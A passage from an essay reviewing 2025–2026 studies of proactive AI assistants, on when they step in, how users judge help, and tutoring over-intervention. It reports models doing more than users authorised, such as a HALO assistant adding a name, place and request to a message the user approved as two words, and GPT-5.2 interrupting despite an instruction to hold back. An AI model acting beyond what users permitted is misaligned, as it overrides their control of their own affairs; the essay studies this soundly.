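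Coco's method treats apparent missed needs as evidence against staying silent, but has no equivalent sign that silence was welcome. Someone who repeats an operation may seem to need help but prefer to do it by hand. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such signs indicate possible opportunities to help, not confirmed preferences, and they expect later feedback to correct errors. That correction works only if people keep rejecting help they do not want.

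### What decides the direction

Selective feedback and fading objections therefore have opposite effects. As long as people readily dismiss unwanted help and the system counts those dismissals, its uncorrected errors will mostly be failures to offer help, and it will tend to intervene too rarely. Once people stop objecting, or the developer counts only acceptances, little prevents it from intervening too often. Methods that search for missed needs make it more likely to intervene, which is a problem unless it was offering too little help, in which case it is an improvement.

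Uninstalls can lead a company to make its assistant interrupt more or less often, depending on how it counts them. Suppose 60 of 100 users like the interruptions and 40 do not, and 30 of those 40 leave. Approval among the remaining users rises from 60 to 86 per cent. A company that learns only from current users would take this as a reason to interrupt more, while one that treats the 30 departures as failures would interrupt less.

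More intervention can also be a sign of progress. Suppose an assistant gets better at judging which appointments its user wants it to move, so that in a typical case it is 80 per cent sure instead of 50 per cent. It should then act where it used to ask, even though its threshold for acting is still 62.5 per cent. The user may also complain less because she has less to complain about. This improvement would be hard to tell from drift using the company's records alone.

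If an assistant acts without asking only when it estimates at least a 62.5 per cent chance that the user wants the action, and its estimates are accurate, users will want at least 62.5 per cent of those actions. With a threshold of 25 per cent, that share could fall as low as 25 per cent. A company could check this share by asking a random sample of users about actions that nobody complained about. If complaints fall while the share of wanted actions holds steady or rises, the assistant has probably earned its users' trust, but if that share falls too, users have probably just stopped objecting.

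## What users prefer, and how far their answers can be trusted

A company that asks users which unrequested actions they wanted relies on them to know. People usually have an answer, but their answer may depend on whether they have ever used such an assistant, and the reasons they give may not match their choices. They can also be pleased with help that didn't benefit them.

### A button and a timer

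Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, compared help on request with help that arrives after a pause. They recruited 66 people online to solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars forwards or backwards on a crowded six-by-six grid to clear the red car's path to the exit. The AI assistant was a search program that always found the shortest solution from the current position. It made the same moves whoever started the help, so the researchers could change the trigger without changing the help.

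They randomly assigned 22 people to each of three groups. One group got no help. People in the button group clicked when they wanted help and chose how many moves the AI should make. Before each puzzle, people in the timer group chose how long they had to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make, for example five moves after ten seconds. Selecting or moving a car reset the timer, and nobody could change its settings during a puzzle. People in the button and timer groups could stop the AI once it had started.

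Each puzzle came with a budget of $3, which fell by 1 cent a second and by 5 cents for every AI move. Participants received $4 for taking part, plus their average remaining budget as a bonus. The AI took up to a second per move, so each of its moves cost up to 6 cents. Using it could save money for someone who would otherwise have stayed stuck for half a minute, but not for someone who found a good move every four seconds. Everyone first solved two puzzles unaided, so that the researchers could account for differences in skill, and then five more with whatever help their group had.

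The AI reduced wasted moves, but the three groups completed similar shares of the puzzles and made similar progress for each dollar spent. Button and timer users also took similar amounts of help, averaging 24 and 21 moves respectively in the puzzles where they used any.

The unassisted group ended with the most money. Its lead was just significant over the timer group (p = 0.049) but not over the button group (p = 0.080). The two leads were almost the same size, though, and the button and timer groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.964), so this is not evidence against the timer in particular. On average, help at this price seems not to have been worth the money, whether the user or the system started it.

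After the last puzzle, the two assisted groups rated the AI on several scales from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Button | Timer | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and reliability | 4.6 | 5.3 | No |
| Helpfulness and effectiveness | 4.1 | 5.0 | Yes, for help used or progress made |
| Quality and sufficiency of the help | 3.8 | 4.8 | Yes, for help used or progress made |
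| How understandable the AI was | 4.0 | 4.5 | No |
| Teamwork | 4.1 | 4.8 | No |

The timer group gave higher ratings throughout, but none of the raw differences was significant. For helpfulness, p was 0.097, which means a gap this large would turn up about one time in ten if the trigger made no difference. The gap became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help (p = 0.028) or how far they had got (p = 0.039), but not when they adjusted for the money left (p = 0.083).

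The adjusted results are weak evidence. The trigger may affect how much help people use and how much progress they make, and adjusting for an effect of the trigger can create a difference as well as reveal one. The researchers also ran 15 such comparisons, of which four had p-values below 0.05. People probably liked the AI no less when a timer started it, and perhaps somewhat more.

Luo and colleagues think the timer spared people from repeatedly deciding whether to ask for help. One user said the AI's help felt like "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely". Help came later with the timer, after an average of 7.3 seconds of idleness, compared with 4.7 seconds for button users. Two button users, who did not know the other version existed, said the AI should step in when they paused or struggled. One timer user would have preferred a button.

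Some impressions of the AI were wrong. Several people in both groups thought its moves were random or pointless, and one suspected it of choosing incorrect moves on purpose, although the program always took the shortest route. Evidently, users can be unimpressed by even the best possible move if they can't see where it leads.

The result gives little support to assistants that decide for themselves when to help. Timer users set the trigger, chose the amount of help and could revise both before every puzzle, so the system never had to judge whether they were stuck. The timer is closer to the dentist's patient who asks for a check every morning than to Claude Duet, which estimates what is urgent. Nobody tried both versions, so the study compared ratings of the AI rather than asking people to choose between a button and a timer. The session lasted only about half an hour, too short for novelty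 to fade or for people to learn which settings suited them, and the groups were too small to detect any but a large difference.

### What people say before they have tried it

Luo and colleagues asked the 22 people who had worked alone what help they would have liked. Fifteen wanted small hints at critical points, often just a single move, and one of them added that hints take away the satisfaction of solving the puzzle. Seventeen wanted the AI to be a tool, not a teammate or a coach. People generally thought they should control more than 80 per cent of the moves to feel they had accomplished something.

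Participants' preferred trigger depended on how they solved puzzles. Of the 12 who planned systematically, 10 wanted help only on request. Of the 9 who worked by trial and error, 5 preferred help that responded to failed attempts. The difference makes sense because a planner who sits still for ten seconds may be thinking well, and an idle timer would interrupt her. Someone who works by trial and error makes failed attempts on the board that a system can detect. But five out of nine is barely a majority, and a person's strategy may change with the puzzle.

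These people were imagining an assistant they had not used. Those who had the help button took an average of 24 AI moves in each puzzle where they used it. To make 80 per cent of the moves themselves, they would have needed about 97 moves by hand in under five minutes. That is possible if they slid the cars quickly, but people with a help button may well accept more help than people without one think they want.

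One participant's answers also contradicted each other. This person would have liked strategic guidance and wanted the AI to be a coach "because I can grow", but said AI help was unnecessary as long as the puzzle had a solution. A designer could take any of these answers as the participant's preference.

### Urgent emails and laborious ones

People can also be wrong about why they want help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to compare invented requests sent to a project manager at a large technology company. The 16 requests covered every combination of four features: urgent or not, laborious or quick to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or new. In one urgent but quick request, an analyst needs a slide deck resent before a call that starts in a few minutes.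 In a laborious request that can wait, the chief legal officer wants a plan for applying new compliance rules by the end of next month.

Each participant saw 15 pairs of requests and chose the request in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards they ranked the four features by how much each had mattered. The researchers used the 750 choices and the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strongly people wanted help with each request. The model gives each request a strength *π*, and the probability that people choose request 1 over request 2 is *π*₁/(*π*₁ + *π*₂). A request with three times the strength of another should therefore be chosen over the other 75 per cent of the time.

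Laborious requests were clearly stronger, with a correlation of 0.60 between effort and strength. Urgent requests ranked no higher on average than ones that could wait (a correlation of zero), yet participants put urgency first when they ranked the features directly.

Lai and colleagues offer two explanations. Wanting help to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work, and urgent emails come to mind more easily because they are stressful. People who were uncomfortable with AI misjudged themselves most, and all of them ranked urgency first. People who used AI more often were not significantly more accurate, so experience alone may not correct the mistake.

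The study overstates its result by calling it a complete inversion of preferences. Participants gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so they placed effort a close second and were wrong mainly about urgency. It also reports that urgency appeared in 20 per cent of the reasons people gave while choosing and 66 per cent of the accounts they gave afterwards, but the later accounts each covered almost three times as many themes. As a share of all the themes people mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20 to 23 per cent.

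A correlation of zero can also result from opposite effects cancelling out. People seemed to want more help with urgent requests that were routine than with urgent ones that were new, though the study was too small to confirm this. Nobody in the study had a real deadline or received a draft, and urgency may matter more to someone who has only ten minutes left.

To see how such misjudgements would affect a product, Lai and colleagues compared three simple rules for predicting which request a person would choose, each weighting the four features differently.

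| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people said mattered | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Weighting all four features equally predicted people's choices slightly better than weighting them according to what people said. The best rule did significantly better than the one based on people's statements, but the difference was only 27 of the 750 choices. The best rule also had an advantage, because the researchers derived its weights from the same choices they tested it on. Even so, it got just over six in ten choices right, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Most of what people wanted depended on something other than these four features.

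Suppose a user trusts her own account of when she wants help and sets her assistant to offer drafts for urgent emails. It would offer to write the one line that goes with the analyst's slide deck, but would not offer to help with the compliance plan. Lai and colleagues conclude that people don't know themselves well enough to answer settings pages that ask when they want help. They propose that systems learn instead from which suggestions people accept, how long they hesitate and how often they override the system.

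That may replace one unreliable source with another, because acceptances are selective feedback and can contribute to a drift toward intervention. Lai and colleagues also suggest showing users the patterns in their own choices. This seems safer, since a user who sees that she mostly accepts drafts for long replies can decide whether to make that the rule.

A settings page could also borrow the study's method and ask people to choose between a few concrete emails instead of ranking abstract reasons. Some settings need little self-knowledge. A person who misjudges why she wants drafts may still be quite sure that she doesn't want messages after ten at night. The study was also about drafting, and a good reason to draft a reply may not be a good reason to tell the user about an email. The dentist's message takes one line to answer, so it hardly needs a draft, but the patient needs to hear about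 it before Thursday.

### Liking advice and being misled by it

In the Rush Hour puzzles, the AI's moves were always good, so people risked only money by letting it step in. Other assistants make mistakes, and how the help starts may affect whether people catch them. In *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?*, Nair, Gressel and colleagues (2025) ran a large randomised experiment in which some people received AI advice only on request and others received it unasked. Those who had to ask engaged with the advice more critically and were less likely to be misled.

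Asking may make people more critical because they have to notice what they don't know before they see an answer. Part of the effect may also arise because people who must ask sometimes don't bother, and advice they never see can't mislead them. They would also miss some good advice that way.

Requiring people to ask for AI advice protects them from bad advice only if they sometimes choose not to ask. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment they could request the AI's advice, and in another it appeared automatically. The figures below are for people who had no money at stake.

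| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The two experiments had different participants, so the small difference between 11 and 7 per cent is not a fair test of the trigger. But making advice available only on request did not protect people here. They requested it for an average of 5.3 of the 6 questions, so they saw almost as much advice as they would have if it had appeared automatically. When each correct answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one lost 10 cents, people requested advice for an average of 4.5 questions and got somewhat more answers right, though still fewer than people without AI.

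The advice also made people much more confident. In another of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, when no money was at stake, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 among people who could consult the AI and 30 among people who had no AI. People who feel this sure of wrong answers are unlikely to complain about the advice, so a satisfaction survey would probably miss the harm.

Good advice can reverse the argument, because people who are free to ignore it will miss some of its benefit. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested this with common errors of judgement in a study of 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). Some had no AI, some could click to consult a chatbot, and others had to send it at least one message before they could answer. Forcing people to ask differs slightly from helping them unasked,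 but both take the choice away from the user.

One question concerned sunk costs, money that a person cannot get back. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. Without AI, people were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel if they had made a large non-refundable payment than if they had made a small deposit. The difference was 16 points among people who had to consult the chatbot. Optional advice did not significantly change the effect. Required advice also made people less likely to abandon a sound choice after one unlucky result. On a question about magazine subscriptions, however, the chatbot's reasoning was muddled, and people who had to consult it were misled more by an irrelevant option.

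Of the people who had no AI, 94 per cent finished the survey, compared with 83 per cent of those who could consult it and 70 per cent of those who had to. If the people who left were the ones the advice would have helped least, its benefits are smaller than they look, and BIT found that some could reverse under the worst assumptions. The higher dropout rate among people who had to consult the AI is also some evidence of what users prefer, though some probably left because waiting for its replies raised the typical completion time from six minutes to almost ten.

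### When convenience outweighs control

How much control people want over a task depends on what they want from it. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) had 20 people try two assistants in Google Sheets and in Figma, a design program which none of them had used before. One assistant tried to complete the whole task from a typed request. The other gave illustrated instructions, with buttons that carried out the trivial steps. Users prompted both assistants, so the study is about how much an assistant should do once someone has asked for help. An assistant that starts the help must also decide how much to do, but with less information about what the user wants.

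Most of the 20 participants preferred guidance. With the guided assistant, 18 felt more in control in Google Sheets and 16 in Figma, and 16 thought it taught them more. Six favoured full automation, most of them men who worked in computer science. One explained that he didn't care how to make shapes in Figma and just wanted to get the work done. An older participant said they lacked the patience to experiment.

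The fully automatic assistant worked badly, however, so these preferences may partly reflect its quality. The researchers had built it to fail sometimes, as commercial products did. Nobody finished a task with it. In Google Sheets, people completed 35 per cent of the steps with it, compared with 88.5 per cent with the guided assistant. They spent much of their effort undoing the automatic assistant's mistakes, such as colouring a whole spreadsheet instead of a few cells. Assistants in late 2026 are much more capable, and some of the people who wanted guidance in 2025 might now be happy to let an assistant do the whole task.

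Better automation would not satisfy everyone, though, because some people wanted to learn. One participant wanted to learn the software while doing the task rather than rely on the AI for everything. About half of the participants used what they had learned from the guided assistant in later tasks. Khurana and colleagues conclude that guidance suits unfamiliar software, complex or creative work, and people who want to learn, while fuller automation suits simple, repetitive work and people who mainly want to save time.

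An assistant that has only a user's experience level to go on will often guess wrong about how much the user wants it to do. Newcomers to Figma have reason to want instructions if they will use it every day, but not if they need one web page and will never open the program again. In a follow-up study with 10 people, experienced users liked a version that skipped the steps they had already done, and novices also liked being able to skip steps once they knew them.

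Users' preferences also depend on how hard the task is. In *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, Mayer and Steyvers (2025) gave 198 people a visual judgement task, in some cases with deliberately annoying AI pop-ups that made them wait before answering. People were more likely to turn the AI off after a run of frequent pop-ups, and more likely to turn it back on when the task was hard. But they followed its advice too often on easy problems and too seldom on hard ones. Researchers can use an off switch to learn when people have had enough of an assistant, but not whether they were right to turn it off.

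User control also has drawbacks. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, recommends help on request because writers can then decide when to use the system, but it acknowledges that they may miss useful suggestions and have to remember that help exists. Programmers in a five-day field study wanted to control what kinds of suggestions an assistant made, and when and how they engaged with them. But *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) recommends that the assistant also learn from their behaviour, so that they don't have to specify everything.

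Convenience is therefore the better guide when someone wants only the result and would quickly notice a bad one. The dentist's patient loses almost nothing if her assistant checks for scheduling clashes every morning without asking, because she can dismiss a false alarm in a moment. The case for unprompted help is stronger if she has set limits in advance, as the timer users did, because she has already decided when she will get help and how much.

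User control should take priority when people are trying to learn, when the choice depends on something only they know, such as whether a client would mind moving a meeting, or when a wrong answer would look just like a right one. In the last case, people may be content without control. The film questions are the clearest example, because the participants who could consult the AI were the most confident and the least often correct.

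The people who gain most from convenience can also be the least able to notice mistakes. The computer scientists who let the assistant build their web page were comfortable fixing what it produced. Someone who hands over a task because she doesn't understand it has an equally good reason to prefer convenience, but if the result is wrong, she may not know until someone tells her.

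## How well systems judge when to step in, and what early help does to learning

If people cannot always tell whether help did them good, it matters a lot how well the assistant judges when to give it. This is hardest to judge in teaching, because a student can welcome a correct hint and still learn less than if she had kept trying on her own.

Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. A student who gets a hint finishes sooner and wastes less time on dead ends, but working out the step herself may have been the point of the exercise. Without a hint, though, she may stay stuck and practise very little. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven explored the dilemma in 2007 in experiments with tutoring software, and studies of human tutors suggest when to step in. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*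 (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which tutors let students do as much of the work as possible but stepped in on errors quickly enough to stop them floundering. Other research it cites found that learning clustered around impasses, when a student got stuck, made a mistake or felt unsure, which suggests that help given before any impasse probably comes too early.

The dilemma remains when a system waits for a request. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies that language models gave to 203 students on a university AI course, and more than 95 per cent either explained the material or solved the problem. After accounting for students' earlier grades and chat use, Lee and Park found that how much the replies gave away added little to predictions of exam results, so the replies may have done no harm.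 Students do not necessarily want less help, either. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) cites a classroom assistant that never showed solution code, and whose users consistently wanted more directness than was good for them.

### A teacher that may interrupt once

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, tested whether language models can pick the right moment to help. They used 1,500 problems, split equally among code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the student and wrote out its reasoning. Another model played the teacher, which had the correct solution and saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher chose to wait or to interrupt with a message. It could interrupt only once, and the student then carried on. The teachers were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B,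 Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.2.

The AI teachers could send only one message and had little to lose by waiting, so a good teacher in their position would usually have held back until something went wrong. They stepped in on 90 per cent of problems, on average 18 per cent of the way through. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B interrupted in 98 and 100 per cent of the cases where the student would have succeeded alone. In debugging and brain teasers, they typically did so after about ten words. One puzzle changed BEETROOT into YOURSELF a letter at a time, and the answer was "be true to yourself". The student had written only that the sequence started with "BEETRO" when GPT-5.2 interrupted and told it to hear the opening word as "be true to". Gemini 3 Flash stepped in less often. In mathematics it did so on 37 per cent of problems, and on only 13 per cent of those the student would have got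 right.

Teo and colleagues then showed the teachers the student's whole attempt and its result before they decided whether to help. The teachers stepped in on 54 per cent of problems and on fewer than 3 per cent of the successful attempts, which means they helped with more than nine in ten of the failures. A real tutor doesn't know the result in advance, so any rule that weighs benefit against interruption needs a forecast of what the student would do if left alone. Without the result, most of these teachers had behaved as if the student would fail.

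The set-up may account for part of the 90 per cent. A typical debugging attempt ran to about 1,200 characters, and a teacher had to decline about 24 times to avoid interrupting. A teacher with a 5 per cent chance of stepping in each time would still interrupt on 71 per cent of problems (1 − 0.95²⁴). Repeated chances to interrupt cannot explain GPT-5.2's behaviour, because it hardly ever declined. It still stepped in after the first piece when the researchers showed it debugging attempts in pieces of 300 characters or a full sentence. Telling it to "only intervene if truly necessary" changed nothing, though they tried that instruction only with GPT-5.2 and only on debugging.

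Fifty people also took the teacher's role on 30 of the brain teasers. Half saw the reasoning as it unfolded, and the other half read the whole attempt first.

| On the same 30 brain teasers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning unfolds piece by piece** | | |
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average moment of stepping in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in where the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% |
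| **Whole attempt known in advance** | | |
| Stepped in | 79% | 71% |
| Average moment of stepping in | 63% of the way through | 57% of the way through |
| Stepped in where the student would have succeeded | 40% | 0% |

People waited much longer when they could not see the outcome. The comparison with the models is slightly biased in people's favour, because a person had to press a key to interrupt, whereas a model had to answer yes or no after every piece, and people could also leave a message after reading to the end. More than half of the people also had no teaching experience, so their decisions are not an ideal standard. But when the reasoning unfolded piece by piece, people revealed the full solution in 5 per cent of their messages, compared with 14 per cent for the models. People who already knew that the student had succeeded sometimes wrote to praise it, or to correct a flawed step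 that had not affected the outcome. The models did not intervene in those cases, which suggests that they treated teaching as a matter of getting the answer right.

The interruptions did help the student get problems right. Across all 1,500 problems, a wrong answer became right after 25.5 per cent of interruptions, and a right answer became wrong after 5.4 per cent. When the teachers knew the result beforehand, the net gain per interruption rose from 20 to 30 percentage points, and almost no interruptions did harm. But these teachers interrupted less often, and their total gain was slightly smaller. Per 100 problems, they added about 16 right answers with 54 interruptions, while teachers who didn't know the result added about 18 with 90. Someone who wanted only right answers would therefore have little reason to object to the more frequent interruptions.

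The researchers tested for learning by giving the student 300 new problems that needed the same skills, along with a record of the earlier problem and the teacher's help. Compared with having no record, accuracy fell by 2 points in mathematics and 4 in debugging and rose by 4 in brain teasers, but none of these changes was reliable. Teo and colleagues suggest that the teacher's messages were too specific to the original problem. But a record of the student's own unaided attempt did not reliably help either. The student was a language model that read about its earlier work and received no further training, so it could not build a skill by struggling or lose one through too much help. The result is compatible with the assistance dilemma, but it is not evidence that early help harms people's learning.

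### Newer models and a possible cause

OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have since released newer models, and later tests have used different tasks. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as personal assistants with access to email, calendar, chat, contacts and payments. The models included Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. At chosen moments in 400 invented situations, a model could look things up before deciding whether to stay silent, alert the user, prepare something or act. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of the responses.

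The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 73 per cent of the time, while the worst, GPT-OSS-20B, did so 30 per cent of the time. Of the responses that annotators rejected, 61 per cent came too early or did more than the situation or the user's permission justified. Early responses were almost three times as common as late ones.

The two most successful models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed silent about 30 per cent of the time, while seven of the other eight did so at most 5 per cent of the time. The small Qwen3.5-9B stayed silent in 21 per cent of cases but still did badly, so a model must also judge when silence is appropriate. Gemini 3.8 Flash looked things up before staying silent, running an average of 17 commands before its acceptable silences, slightly more than before its acceptable interventions.

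The situations were designed to include moments when help would be premature, so the 61 per cent is not an estimate for everyday life. The annotators were also judging on behalf of fictional people. Even so, newer models evidently still tend to step in too soon, and the differences between them are large.

*DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) traces the habit to training data. Tutoring models learn from examples in which the teacher replies to everything the student says. Whoever writes those replies can usually see the correct answer, which makes stepping in nearly always look justified. The trained model steps in as decisively as they do, but without seeing the answer. This cannot be the full explanation, since Teo and colleagues' teachers had the solution in front of them and interrupted anyway.

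Pal and colleagues measure an intervention by comparing it with doing nothing. In a situation *x*, the value of an action *a* is

IV(*x*, *a*) = *μ*(*x*, *a*) − *μ*(*x*, *a*₀)

where *a*₀ means not intervening and *μ* is the student's average progress afterwards, scored 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for none. If a hint leads to average progress of 0.8 and silence to 0.7, the hint is worth only 0.1. Nearly half the interventions in the tutoring data they examined had a value of zero or less.

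They then trained a tutor to decide, before composing any words, whether to intervene, and to learn less from low-value interventions. One version subtracts 0.25 from the log probability of every intervention, so the tutor intervenes only when doing so is at least about 1.28 times as probable as staying silent. In simulated sessions of three problems, it interrupted a student who was already right 3 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 90 per cent for four other tutors. The student solved all three problems in 56 per cent of sessions, compared with 44 per cent with the best of the other tutors.

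However, tutors that interrupt less can miss mistakes. In single-problem tests, Pal and colleagues' tutors accepted 34 to 39 per cent of wrong responses, while the tutor that most often interrupted correct students accepted 13 per cent. In the longer sessions, a separate checker stopped the tutor from approving wrong final answers. Without the checker, the tutor approved 29 per cent of them. The students in all these tests were also language models.

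### Experiments with human learners

In a study by Kotalwar and colleagues, 117 adults who had previously studied calculus spent 35 minutes solving problems on paper under a phone camera, with GPT-5.6 Sol as their tutor. In one group, the tutor could read only typed messages. In the second, it could also see the page when a participant asked for help. In the third, it also watched the page between requests and could speak first.

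The researchers required this last tutor to wait by default and not to treat a pause alone as a sign of trouble. It could speak when it saw a clear and consequential error, or when the learner had stayed on the same unfinished step for some time. When it responded to an error, it had to name the error and give one hint without writing out the correction.

The tutor examined the page 5,047 times and chose to wait 96 per cent of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the apparently opposite result for Teo and colleagues' teachers, which was counted per problem rather than per look. The tutor sent 167 unrequested messages, about two for every three problems attempted, and all but ten pointed out a visible error. Precise rules about what counts as evidence may produce restraint where a general request for it did not, although the model was also newer and the task was different.

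The people who received these messages agreed that the messages supported progress (5.5 out of 7) and disagreed that they interrupted work (2.5). Twelve of the 40 people in the group wanted the tutor to take more initiative, and 11 of them had already received unrequested help. On a nine-question test without AI, the average scores, adjusted for earlier scores, were 4.9 for the group whose tutor could speak first, 4.2 for the group whose tutor saw the page only on request, and 4.7 for the text-only group. None of the differences was significant, and the experiment could not have detected a gap smaller than about 0.9 points.

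A second experiment, at the Technical University of Munich, had a similar result (*Should AI Ask First?*, 2026). In it, 81 people watched a 14-minute video on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability based on evidence. Some had an AI mentor that answered only when asked. The others had a mentor that also started short exchanges at natural breaks, such as new chapters, unless they had just been talking to it.

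| | Mentor that waited | Mentor that started exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages per learner | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| Learners who never used the mentor | 32% | 8% |

The mentor that spoke first did a lot to overcome help avoidance. Its users had deeper conversations and attempted more answers than those whose mentor waited for them to start. Both groups improved on the test, with no significant difference between them, but people whose mentor waited reported more choice and control.

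Neither experiment shows that unrequested help harms or improves learning, though a single session is a short time to detect either effect. Maniktala and colleagues found better unaided work after days of well-aimed hints, and *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) cites studies in which proactive AI support improved comprehension and depth of reasoning. The loss that Liu, Christian and colleagues found came from requested answers. How much of the answer the help provides may therefore matter more to learning than who starts it.

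### Timing at work, and learning it from feedback

A finished task is a simpler clue to when to offer help than a student's reasoning. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, a study by researchers at JetBrains, Carnegie Mellon and TU Delft, followed 15 professional developers for five days of ordinary work while an assistant in their code editor offered suggestions about code quality. Developers opened 52 per cent of the offers that came just after they had committed changes (recorded a finished piece of work) and 46 per cent of those that followed an unclear request. When an offer came after they had rejected an edit by the AI, they opened 31 per cent and dismissed 62 per cent.

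The moments differed in more than timing. Someone who has just rejected an AI's edit may not want more AI, however well the offer is timed, and one developer said the offers felt like "advertisement". The 62 per cent also represents only about 24 dismissals. Developers responded to unrequested code suggestions in 45 seconds on average, compared with 101 seconds when they had started the chat, but the unrequested suggestions were more often ready-made changes they could apply directly. Opening a suggestion also does not mean it helped, and only 27 per cent of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable. Use fell from 18 machines on the first day to 8 on the fifth, although the share of offers opened held steady among those who remained.

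An assistant could also use each user's reactions to learn when to offer her help. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, had a language model play 1,000 people with different jobs, routines and tastes, and trained a small assistant on their reactions to offers of help. The assistant then adapted to each simulated user. When she rejected or ignored an offer, or rated some aspect of it badly, the system shifted the assistant's internal signals toward the behaviour she had described.

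Xuan and colleagues scored timing by how often the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched what the user would have accepted. The untrained model's choices matched 14 per cent of the time. Training on the simulated population raised this to 82 per cent, and adding individual feedback raised it to about 88 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general want. The gain from individual feedback was not statistically significant on unfamiliar activities.

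These scores depend heavily on which model simulates the user. GPT-4.1 simulated the users in training. When Claude Sonnet 4 replaced it, the timing score fell to 55 per cent, and with Llama 3.1 70B it fell to 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. An assistant that has learned when one group of users wants help may therefore misjudge the timing badly for another group.

Across 500 simulated interactions, the assistant showed no clear drift toward intervening too much or too little, which is some evidence that drift toward intervention is not inevitable. The design limits drift by capping the effect of feedback and letting old feedback fade, which pulls the assistant back toward its starting behaviour. But a simulated user does not grow tired of objecting, and the assistant received feedback only after it had stepped in.

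Thirty-four real people then compared responses to illustrated everyday scenes and preferred the personalised response 62 per cent of the time. In a sequence of ten scenes, people whose assistant adapted reported more trust and satisfaction than people whose assistant did not. That difference is only suggestive, because the 34 people were split into three groups.

### What better timing would settle

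Better timing would settle much of the dispute, but not all of it. In Pei and colleagues' test, about two-thirds of the responses that annotators rejected came too early or too late. Another 28 per cent came at the right moment, but the reminders among them mostly said too little and the actions mostly went too far. In one situation, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers", and Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning.

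People who object to interference may also object to a well-timed interruption. The Munich mentor spoke at natural breaks, yet people still felt less in control. Kotalwar and colleagues found no such loss, but they asked about control over the next mathematical step, which a student can have without any say in when the tutor speaks.

Little disagreement remains about when to help the dentist's patient. She gains nothing from discovering the clash herself, so an assistant can do little better than mention it promptly without interrupting a phone call. The best time to help a learner depends on what she is trying to do. Of Kotalwar and colleagues' participants, 21 wanted more concrete steps and 16 wanted to work out the steps themselves. One wanted the tutor to point out mistakes unprompted but never the next step. The same student may want a mistake pointed out at once when finishing homework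 at midnight, but want time to find it herself when revising for an exam. Her working could look identical both times, so the tutor would have to ask which she wants.

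## Whether assistants in use are moving toward acting first

Experiments can show when an assistant offers help in a chosen situation, but not whether the assistants people use every day act on their own more than they did a year ago. The fullest public record is on Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for reading, writing and running code. Its more experienced users let it do more without asking for approval, and in August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several plans to a mode that rarely asks. But these users had already given it a task. There is less evidence about unrequested help, and some of it suggests that assistants are moving away from acting first.

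### How people supervise Claude Code

At its release, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". Users could turn on full auto-approval instead and could interrupt the agent at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of them, while people with around 750 used it in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

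Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Someone who approves each step can say no at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to say no. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that more interruptions don't necessarily indicate closer supervision, since people may be raising the same objections in a different way. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

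People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. They also stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

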